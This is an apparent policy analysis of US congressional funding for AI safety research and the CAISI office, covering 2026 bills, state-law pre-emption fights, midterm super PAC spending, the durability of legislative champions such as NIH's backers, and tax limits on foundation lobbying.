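The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) specifies no funding amount in its section on CAISI, but it would require the centre to set up a consortium of universities, companies and civil society groups, consult it at least quarterly and report to Congress each year on what its members contributed. Lieu's bill includes a similar consortium, while H.R. 9363 would only require the director to seek outside advice. A standing consortium could help build support because its members would have a reason to watch CAISI's budget and would already know one another when they needed to write to Congress.

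The CREATE AI Act would probably attract the widest support among universities. It would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Obernolte said it would help researchers build "safe and trustworthy AI", but safety research would be only one of many possible uses. Setting aside computing time for safety research would guarantee it a share, and would be easier to audit than a share of grants because the system's operators could log who used it.

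The committee rejected two amendments in recorded votes. One would have written the NSF's programme for expanding AI research capacity into law, and the other would have created up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. Either would have spread AI money more widely and given more districts a local institution with a stake in federal AI spending.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't become law before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

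### What pre-emption cost

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. The groups that opposed it should have been among CAISI's strongest supporters.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had organised the April letter asking for more CAISI funding. Its president, Brad Carson, called the pre-emption of state laws a "generational mistake", and the group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed it because of pre-emption. Cybersecurity Dive reported that labour groups, civil society groups and Democrats in Congress objected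 too, while some Republicans disliked the regulation. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

So a group that had campaigned for CAISI's budget was now fighting a bill that would have authorised $100 million a year, ten times the office's 2026 ceiling. It had little choice if it thought state laws mattered, because permission to spend money is a poor trade for laws that already bind developers.

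On 18 June, two weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte introduced the part on CAISI as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Its sponsors included Babin and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The bill left out pre-emption and won every vote in committee, but it provided only a fifth of the money.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the science committee is smaller and friendlier to CAISI than the House as a whole, and the draft never came to a vote, so nobody can count the votes that pre-emption lost. Pre-emption also attracted support, since it is the part of these bills that developers want most. Without it, they have less reason to spend their lobbying budgets on the rest.

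A 2025 vote shows the danger more clearly. Senators added $500 million for AI projects to a large budget bill, on the condition that states taking the money stop regulating AI. The Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. Senators had several objections to the ban, and some had little interest in the $500 million, but the money wasn't enough to save the ban.

The sponsors have since narrowed their offer. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States would keep their laws protecting children and rules for businesses that use AI, which may win back some opponents. But the bill also drops the $100 million and moves the job of licensing auditors from CAISI to a new Commerce Department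 official, so CAISI's supporters could end up with the pre-emption they disliked and none of the money that came with it.

### A worked comparison

Suppose supporters could get $40 million for AI safety research in its first year, either inside a larger programme or as a separate budget line. Inside the larger programme, the research has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, but managers move a tenth of its money to other things every year. With its own line, it keeps its full budget while it lasts, but has only an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that funding never returns once it is cancelled.

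The expected budget in any year is the chance that the programme still exists multiplied by what it would then receive.

| Year | Bundled: chance of surviving | Bundled: budget if it survives, $ million | Bundled: expected, $ million | Dedicated: chance of surviving | Dedicated: expected, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 100% | 40.0 |
| 2 | 95% | 36.0 | 34.2 | 80% | 32.0 |
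| 3 | 90% | 32.4 | 29.2 | 64% | 25.6 |
| 4 | 86% | 29.2 | 25.0 | 51% | 20.5 |
| 5 | 81% | 26.2 | 21.4 | 41% | 16.4 |
| **Total** | | | **about 150** | | **about 134** |

Bundling is expected to provide about $15 million more than the dedicated line. Its expected budget falls by 14.5 per cent a year, because 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, while the dedicated line's falls by 20 per cent. The two routes would tie over any time horizon if erosion were 15.8 per cent a year, since 0.95 × 0.842 is about 0.80.

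The totals don't show how the programmes' risks differ, which would matter to a laboratory director. In year five, the bundled programme probably still exists but has lost a third of its budget, while the dedicated one has either its full budget or, more likely, nothing. A long experiment might do better with the smaller but steadier funding, but a testing office that needs a minimum number of specialists might be useless at $26 million.

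Some of these assumptions look too harsh when compared with past budgets. The NSF's budget fell by about 4 per cent a year between fiscal 2023 and 2026, much less than the assumed 10 per cent, although a small topic inside the NSF could lose funding faster than the whole agency. The assumed 80 per cent is far too pessimistic for a budget line with a constituency as strong as the manufacturing centres'.

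If organised supporters raised the dedicated line's yearly chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent, its expected total would rise to about $164 million and it would become the better choice. In this example, a constituency is therefore worth about $29 million over five years. A set-aside with a 95 per cent yearly chance of survival and no erosion would bring in more, about $181 million, but only if the larger budget held steady and nobody filled the share with relabelled work.

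CAISI doesn't have that constituency yet, so its supporters have good reason to accept legal status for it as part of a larger bill, provided the bill leaves state laws mostly alone. For university research, a share of the NSF's AI money looks more promising than a new budget line that few people would defend. CAISI's budget needs only a small change in wording. In the fiscal 2027 statement, negotiators could replace "up to" with "no less than" in the sentence that funds the office. This wouldn't increase NIST's total funding, but NIST would have to ask the committees before spending the money on something else.

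## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 elections

Few voters will ever know whether Congress wrote "up to" or "no less than" beside CAISI's $10 million. Voters can still affect the budget indirectly, if legislators believe that people who worry about AI will reward them for doing something about it. Many candidates backed by pro-safety groups won in November 2026, but their wins may not bring more money for safety research. Worrying about AI is different from wanting the government to regulate it, and both are different from being willing to pay for research on it.

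### What people told pollsters

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The question didn't separate people who feared losing a job from people who feared that nobody could control the technology.

Support for regulation is broader still. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent preferred the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules. Republicans and Democrats both chose the rules by large margins. However, the question paired AI safety with data security, which many people care about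 for other reasons.

It is harder to tell how much any of this matters to voters. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, very few mentioned AI. The subject had become much more prominent by the midterms. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. But voters can call many issues major when a pollster asks about them one at a time. The poll also combined AI and data centres, so it doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of rogue AI.

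None of these questions covered research or its cost. Since most people surveyed by Gilens and his colleagues favoured disaster prevention, many would probably favour AI safety research too. Pollsters would learn more by asking respondents to choose between spending a specific sum on it, such as $100 million a year for government testing, imposing a charge on developers, and using the money for something else.

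### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but can't give them money or coordinate with them. The best-known network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

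Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, by Gage's account, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit couldn't spend its money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group with plenty of money for its other work can ask other donors to pay for campaigning.

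Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly tried to defeat politicians they considered too friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance received money from teachers' unions and people who work in AI.

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million directly on races. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, about 60 per cent more. Much of the pro-regulation groups' money also came from AI companies' staff and founders. A different tracker, run by the writer Molly White, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change both totals.

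Donors gave much more than these figures suggest. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million given by AI developers and a few wealthy individuals to industry-affiliated super PACs and non-profits. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and some of the remaining difference may be issue advertising, which groups don't always have to report as campaign spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

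### The races

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is about twice what CAISI receives in a year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress but did not gain an obvious ally. Other state legislators could conclude from the race that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opposition, or that it attracts even more money in support.

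After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million more, mostly on safe seats, which is a cheap way to add victories. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The table shows how the candidates Gage names did in the general election and leaves out most of the safe seats.

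| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Scott Wiener (California), Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

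Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Every Democrat in the table won, and the one Republican winner, Ricketts, was running against an independent. Moskowitz and Singer ran against each other in Florida, where Leading the Future's candidate beat Public First's. If a pro-safety endorsement had brought in many votes, more of Public First's Republicans should have won.

Two groups spent money to punish the industry's allies, and all ten of the candidates they targeted lost. The groups' combined total is 11 because both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the swing against Republicans.

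Wiener's victory is little evidence about swing voters because his San Francisco district is overwhelmingly Democratic. But it gives Congress a member who wrote California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. That law imposed duties on developers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, but made the cluster dependent on money from a later budget.

### How much AI had to do with it

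WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a law firm briefing dated 17 November 2026, puts the Democrats ahead by 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races not yet included. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue among many. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

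Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI a larger role, writing that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also attributes the wins partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about technology.

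The best evidence for a backlash comes from the ballot measures. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local votes across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Data centres are most likely to reach the ballot where residents already oppose them, so these places weren't a random sample, but the result is still remarkable. Before election day, Democrats had run advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

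That is only about a quarter of such races, and Democrats made gains far beyond places with data centres. The party won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim's reading therefore seems closer to the truth for Congress as a whole, though Chow's may be right about particular seats. A fair test would compare Democrats who ran the advertisements with similar Democrats who didn't.

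What voters were angry about matters more for a research budget. Someone who votes to stop a data centre wants lower bills or a quieter neighbourhood, and a better method for detecting deception in a language model doesn't provide either of those.

### Would pro-safety victories bring research money?

There is a reasonable case that Democrats would fund NIST's research more generously. They will control both Appropriations Committees from January 2027. Chris Van Hollen is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that writes NIST's budget, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was ready to support Obernolte's $100 million amendment. There is also a modest precedent, since the Democratic Senate's proposed increase for NIST's research in fiscal 2024 was several times the Republican House's.

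Legislators also have less reason to fear the industry. Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered (three by Gage's count, only South Carolina by Hashim's). Public First has shown it can raise tens of millions of dollars, and its spokesman, Brad Carson, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. So the people asking for research money now have close ties to a campaign network that can help or hurt a candidate.

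However, that network has the most influence on questions that voters can follow. An opponent can easily run an advertisement attacking a senator for voting against AI safety rules, but an advertisement about leaving CAISI's funding at $10 million would be less effective because most viewers wouldn't know what CAISI is.

Legislators could also respond mainly with regulation, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, and leave the research budget alone. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stricter than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He also thinks strict liability for developers or pauses on building data centres may be possible. Any new money could go instead to displaced workers and families with high electricity bills, who have more votes than safety researchers.

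The president remains an obstacle, though less of one for CAISI than for university research. By WilmerHale's seat totals, Democrats would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators to override a veto. Even an ordinary spending bill would normally need five Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Trump would have little reason to veto a bill over an increase for CAISI that his budget requested. But if a Democratic Congress refuses the cuts he wants at the NSF, the result could be another long stopgap that doesn't increase funding for any agency.

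Some Democrats may hesitate to expand CAISI while this administration runs it. WilmerHale expects the new majority to ask how two name changes and recent changes in leadership and staffing have affected the office's capacity and independence. Hearings on these questions could lead appropriators to give CAISI a larger budget with conditions, such as a requirement to publish results, or to give the money to another organization.

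Mandatory testing is probably the most promising link between the election and public research. If Congress requires government approval before a company releases a powerful model, an understaffed testing office will delay those releases. Developers will then want the office to be well staffed, as drug companies do with the FDA, and senators will hear about the shortage from businesses as well as campaigners. The resulting funding would go mainly to testing existing models, with much less for long-term research on controlling future ones.

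Timing is a reason to put money into that bill. If the outgoing Congress finishes the 2027 spending law in December, the new majority's first regular chance to fund CAISI will be the spending law for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. A testing law passed in the spring could appropriate money immediately, or let the office charge developers, as Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have done.

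## How to tell whether legislative champions will last

CAISI nearly lost its most persistent sponsor in November. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill to put the office into law, won another term in a race that the Associated Press didn't call until 16 November. He is one of only four Republicans left in California's delegation of 52 (Miller, 2026, *5 races that changed the face of California’s congressional delegation*).

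A legislative champion is a legislator, such as Obernolte, who repeatedly uses effort and bargaining power to get a programme funded. Champions retire, lose elections and change their interests, so it matters whether funding would continue without them. Funding is durable if it survives the loss of a champion, a change of party control and a serious attempt to cut it. To count as surviving, it has to keep most of its purchasing power, since a programme can exist for decades while inflation erodes its budget.

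By this standard, CAISI has passed one test, though with a very small budget. FedScoop reported that it received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, so its funding held steady through the change of president in 2025, apart from a small loss to inflation. Nobody has yet made a serious attempt to cut it.

### How long federal programmes live

In *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tested the saying that government programmes never die. They followed every federal domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished programmes that ended from those that were merged, moved or restructured. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to laws after they pass, summarised the results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has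 about a 1 per cent chance of ending outright and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing form. About 15 per cent end within twenty years.

Over a decade, those yearly risks add up to about a 10 per cent chance of ending and a 34 to 40 per cent chance of ending or changing form. CAISI changed form less than two years after its creation, when the administration gave it a new name and mission.

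Berry, Burden and Howell also found that a Congress is more likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. Founding a programme just after a landslide is therefore risky. Hashim calls November's result the Democrats' best since Watergate by some metrics, so Republicans will probably regain seats before long. A CAISI law passed in 2027 could soon depend on a very different Congress.

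Support from both parties reduces that risk. Patashnik cites *Congress in Reverse*, by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law if one party passed it alone than if half of each party voted for it. The committee approved CAISI's bill unanimously, though such votes can exaggerate how much members agree. At the same session, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, didn't offer an amendment on how data centres affect local communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw a data centre bill if she did, Roll Call reported.

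### Why some reforms hold

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examines reforms that Congress passed for the general public, often against the wishes of organised interests. He argues that the reforms that last break up the network of agencies, committees and groups that ran the old policy, and give new groups a reason to defend the new one.

Airline deregulation is his clearest example of success. In *How to sustain reforms*, a review of the book, Kelman (2008) explains that Congress abolished the agency that had defended the old rules. Some airlines that had benefited from those rules went bankrupt, while new ones started up and companies invested in routes that made sense only without the rules. By then, restoring the rules would have been expensive.

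The 1990s reforms to government purchasing were less secure. Many officials liked the new flexibility, and some technology suppliers gained business. But the old interest groups remained, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from defending sensible risks. Kelman, who had helped lead the reforms, agreed with this mixed assessment.

A research budget takes much less from anyone than airline deregulation took from the established carriers, so it has fewer opponents. Patashnik's point about investment still applies, though. If AI developers planned their releases around CAISI's tests, or universities hired permanent staff to do safety research, they would lose something when the money stopped. But $10 million a year can't create many such commitments.

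Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that larger programmes tend to be more durable than tiny ones. He also suggested that legislators who have to put expiry dates on some programmes should choose those likely to gain strong lobbies, because the lobbies will get them renewed. Programmes with scattered beneficiaries need to be as permanent as possible, preferably lasting at least a decade. Obernolte's bill would instead let CAISI's legal basis expire after five years.

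### What effectiveness scores measure

The best-known attempt to rank legislators comes from Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman, who run the Center for Effective Lawmaking. Their Legislative Effectiveness Score follows each member's bills through five stages, from introduction to becoming law. A bill that names a post office counts for 1 point, an ordinary bill for 5 and a significant one for 10. At each stage, they calculate the member's share of all the points in that chamber. They then average the five shares and multiply by the number of legislators, which makes the average score 1, according to the center's *Methodology*.

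Passing laws matters far more to the score than introducing bills. In the 2023–25 Congress, House members sponsored an average of nearly 23 bills each, but fewer than half a bill per member became law. If the mix of bills was similar at both stages, an ordinary bill therefore added at least 45 times as much to its sponsor's score by becoming law as by being introduced.

Legislative effectiveness scores are a weak guide to which members win funding. Tom Cole of Oklahoma ranked third among House Republicans with a score of 5.41, and his two bills that became law were a stopgap spending law and another law that extended funding, according to *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025). A member who persuaded negotiators to write "no less than $20 million" for CAISI into a committee statement would get no credit for it in the scores.

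But the scores roughly indicate how much power changes with the majority. In the same Congress, House majority members averaged 1.44, minority members 0.55 and committee chairs 2.47. The gap between the parties was much smaller in the Senate, where the majority averaged 1.11 and the minority 0.88.

Members of the minority party can still succeed by getting their language into other people's bills. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, passed no law of his own in that Congress, but much of the text of ten of his bills became law as part of larger bills, often the annual defence bill. He ranked sixth in the House. Obernolte may need to do the same from January.

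### The medical research budget

Legislators who endorse a programme may still vote against paying for it, as happened during the campaign to double NIH's budget between fiscal 1998 and 2003. In 1997 the Senate backed the doubling by 98 votes to 0 in a non-binding resolution. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, who led the subcommittee that wrote NIH's budget, then proposed adding $1.1 billion to the Senate's budget plan to start paying for it. They lost by 63 to 37, so at least 61 senators who had supported the doubling voted against the money to start it. Specter and Harkin then found $907 million for NIH in their own spending bill by giving less to other programmes.

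Their main allies were Connie Mack of Florida in the Senate and John Porter of Illinois, who chaired the matching House subcommittee. Both Republicans retired in January 2001, when George W. Bush replaced Bill Clinton, but Congress still finished the doubling on time.

Then growth almost stopped. The figures below are approximate.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget, $ billion | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
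| 1998 | 13.7 | Starting point for the doubling |
| 2003 | 27.1 | Doubling complete |
| 2013 | 29.3 | Automatic cuts across the government |
| 2015 | 30.3 | New leaders about to take over the subcommittees |
| 2020 | 41.7 | Five years of large increases |
| 2026 | 49 | Congress had refused a proposed cut of about 40 per cent |

By 2015 NIH's budget bought roughly a fifth less research than in 2003. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories during the boom, so more people were competing for the money. The share of main research proposals that NIH funded fell from about 32 per cent in 2001 to 17 per cent in 2013.

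The decline began while Specter and Harkin still led the subcommittee, taking turns as chair when party control changed, so losing champions can't be the main reason for it. The two senators had reached their target, and Congress was now paying for two wars and large tax cuts. They could protect the budget from deep cuts, but they couldn't make it grow when the total available for their bill was tight.

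In 2009 Specter was one of three Republican senators whose votes helped pass President Obama's economic stimulus, and he secured about $10 billion in it for NIH. The money was one-off, and NIH soon had to manage without it. His vote angered Republicans at home. He expected to lose the Republican primary, so he joined the Democrats, but he lost their primary in 2010.

NIH's budget began growing steadily again after Harkin retired in January 2015. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, took over the Senate subcommittee, with Patty Murray of Washington as its senior Democrat. Cole took over the House subcommittee and worked with Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat. The four raised NIH's budget by almost 40 per cent in five years. When President Trump proposed cutting it by about a fifth for fiscal 2018, they increased it by $3 billion.

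Congress loosened its spending limits late in 2015, just before the first large increase, so the new leaders may not deserve all the credit. Growth slowed again after Blunt retired in January 2023, but Congress also agreed on new limits that year. The effect of a good champion therefore can't be separated from that of a generous budget in NIH's history, and the large increases may well have needed both.

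### Who returns in January

In January 2024, Senators Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young asked appropriators for $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, according to *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin. They got what they asked for. The request was small, about one dollar in every 77,000 of that year's planned non-defence spending, and Schumer, then the majority leader, was helping to negotiate the total.

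The table covers these four and the other main sponsors of CAISI's money or legal status.

| Legislator | What they have sought | Position after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R), House | Bills to write the office into law in 2024 and 2026; $100 million amendment, withdrawn | Re-elected; loses his subcommittee chair |
| Zoe Lofgren (D), House | Said she would have backed the $100 million | Seeking the chair of House Science |
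| Lori Trahan (D), House | Rules for large developers, in a draft with $100 million a year for CAISI | Represents a safe Democratic district |
| Ted Lieu (D), House | A broad AI package with $10 million for CAISI | Represents a safe Democratic district |
| Todd Young (R), Senate | 2024 letter; bills to authorise the office in 2024 and 2026 | Term runs to 2029; in the minority |
| Maria Cantwell (D), Senate | Led the 2024 Senate bill to authorise the institute | Term runs to 2031; in line to chair the Commerce Committee |
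| Chuck Schumer (D), Senate | 2024 letter | Term runs to 2029 |
| Mike Rounds (R), Senate | 2024 letter | Seat was on the November ballot |
| Martin Heinrich (D), Senate | 2024 letter; bill on shared computing for researchers | Term runs to 2031; sits on Appropriations |

The biggest change is in the House Science Committee, where Obernolte will lose power and Lofgren could gain a lot. Lofgren already works with Obernolte, the chairman of the Research and Technology Subcommittee, and in September they introduced a fusion energy bill (Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act*, 2026). If Lofgren took up his CAISI bill and kept him as its main Republican sponsor, CAISI might lose very little from the change of control.

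CAISI may not be one of Lofgren's top priorities, however. The morning after the election, she said her first task as chair would be to stop the "politicization of science" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). She promised to restore support for scientific institutions and to write responsible AI rules, but didn't mention CAISI. Curwood and Doering interviewed her about plans that include repairing the Environmental Protection Agency and climate science (*A New Top Priority for House Democrats?*, 2026).

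A committee chair can't simply turn her plans into law. Volden and Wiseman found that House committee chairs in 2023–25 averaged only 1.05 of their own bills enacted, the lowest average since the researchers' records began in 1973.

In the Senate, Cantwell would have the most useful post, because the Commerce Committee oversees NIST. The companion *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) lists her as the highest-scoring Senate Democrat on technology in 2023–25, when she chaired the committee. Rounds ranked fifth among Senate Republicans in the overall scores. Only two of his bills became law on their own, and both named post offices, but he got language from five others into larger laws, which is a useful skill for protecting a small programme.

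Lieu and Obernolte can also reintroduce their April package. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) described it as something of a placeholder for the next Congress, since little time remained in 2026.

### Eight signs of lasting support

Research on durability and the histories of NIH and the manufacturing centres suggest eight things to look for. The thresholds below are judgements, but an outsider could check from public records whether each is met. The scores are for CAISI, the part of AI safety research with the most support in Congress.

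| Sign | Threshold | Evidence for | Evidence against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations seat | A champion sits on the subcommittee that funds NIST | Heinrich and Rounds sit on the full Senate committee; Chris Van Hollen, from NIST's home state, is the subcommittee's senior Democrat | None of the four House members in the table above is an appropriator, and Van Hollen's interest is in NIST as a whole | Partly |
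| Both parties | Lead sponsors from each party | Obernolte with Lieu; Young with Cantwell in 2024 | The parties disagree about CAISI's mission | Yes |
| Repeated effort | The same member tries in two Congresses | Obernolte and Young, 2024 and 2026 | Neither has got a bill enacted | Yes |
| Local stake | The programme pays people in a champion's state or district | NIST's headquarters are in Maryland | CAISI funds no network of local bodies, and Obernolte and Young gain little at home | No |
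| More than the president asked | Congress exceeds the request in two separate years | It found $10 million for the new institute in 2024 | It ignored a larger request for 2025; the CAISI bill would authorise less than the 2027 request | Partly |
| Recovery | Money returns within two years of a cut | None | CAISI has never had to recover from a cut | Untested |
| Successor | A second member with a relevant post has acted independently | Cantwell led her own bill; Lofgren spoke up for $100 million | Both have many other priorities | Yes |
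| Price paid | A champion gives up something valuable for the money | Trahan kept negotiating despite advertisements against pre-emption in her state | That dispute was mainly about regulation; Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment | No |

CAISI's strongest signs of lasting support are the ones that are easiest for a legislator to give, such as putting a name on a bill or reintroducing it two years later. Obernolte may have been right to withdraw his $100 million amendment, because a losing vote could have broken up a friendly coalition. Specter and Harkin lost their vote by a wide margin and still found most of the money a few months later, but they controlled a spending bill, which Obernolte does not.

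The president's support also makes it hard to tell how strong these champions are, because Congress could give CAISI the larger budget he requested without any member fighting for it. The champions would face a harder test if a president later requested no money for CAISI. Specter, Harkin, Blunt and Cole had all given NIH more than presidents wanted, and officials could expect Congress to do it again.

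NIH met nearly all of these thresholds in 2003 and still lost a fifth of its purchasing power, so the signs predict survival better than growth. They can be wrong about survival too. The Superconducting Super Collider had a strong defender in Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded it and whose state expected to make some of its magnets. But it lost three powerful Texan supporters when Jim Wright, the Speaker of the House, resigned in 1989 and Senator Lloyd Bentsen and President George H. W. Bush left their posts in January 1993. Congress cancelled the collider nine months later, despite Johnston's position. The departures weren't the only cause, since the project's cost had also soared.

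### Champions of three different things

Support for CAISI isn't the same as support for AI research, and neither guarantees money for research on AI safety.

The four senators who asked for the institute's $10 million were mainly champions of AI research. Their May 2024 plan for AI policy called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research and development, 3,200 times as much as they had sought for the institute. Much of that research would have had little to do with safety. The same is true of the research that would be supported by the bill to provide shared computing power. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led the bill in the House in 2023, and Obernolte, a Republican, took it over after she retired in January 2025. Support for AI research in Congress has therefore already survived the loss of one champion.

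Obernolte, Young and Cantwell have done the most for CAISI as an institution. Their bills would give it legal standing and duties, and a better-funded office would probably do some safety research. But it could also spend the money on comparing Chinese models with American ones, or on licensing auditors, and its champions could still call that a success.

Nobody in the table mainly champions AI safety research itself. Such a champion would object if CAISI's budget doubled while university research on controlling advanced models got nothing. Lofgren may come closest because she defends the NSF, which funds much of the university work. But in 2024 she opposed a California AI safety bill, partly because she thought it gave too much weight to hypothetical dangers and too little to existing ones. She might want the NSF to spend its safety money on research into fraud or discrimination rather than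 on controlling future systems.

Grants for university safety research would probably fail most of the same eight signs. A sponsor could start to change that with little effort by requesting a specific sum for NSF grants on AI safety in the spring of 2027, when members send appropriators their requests for fiscal 2028. If that request is refused, asking again in 2028 would be better evidence of a champion than the first request.

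## What foundations may pay for, and what past attempts achieved

A legislator seeking NSF grants for AI safety research would need a dollar figure, an explanation of what the money would fund, and some sign of support from constituents. Foundations can pay for much of that preparation, but US tax law restricts how directly they can pay anyone to lobby Congress for funding.

### Who may lobby

The rules depend on what kind of organisation is spending the money. A private foundation usually gets its money from one family or company. Public charities, which include universities and most think tanks, usually draw on many sources. Social welfare organisations can do far more political work than either, but their donors get no tax deduction.

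| Who spends the money | Can it lobby? | Can it take part in election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | No, in effect | No |
| Public charity | Within limits | No |
| Social welfare organisation | Without limit, in pursuit of its purpose | Yes, but not as its main activity |
| Individual | Without limit | Yes |

The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, lists lobbying as penalised spending in *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. A foundation owes a 20 per cent tax on money it spends on lobbying, and a further 100 per cent if it doesn't correct the mistake. Charities may not campaign for candidates at all, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022).

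Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, which includes spending bills. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, legislation covers action by Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as referendums. A foundation could therefore pay experts to persuade NIST to spend more of its existing budget on safety tests, but not to persuade Congress to enlarge that budget.

A message to a legislator or an aide is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it does both and also urges people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number.

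Nonpartisan analysis is an important exception. A foundation-funded study can conclude that Congress should double CAISI's budget if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. Its publishers can't send it only to people on one side or directly urge readers to contact Congress. A detailed study of the tests CAISI can't afford would probably qualify, but a two-page memo with the same recommendation, given only to sympathetic congressional offices, probably wouldn't.

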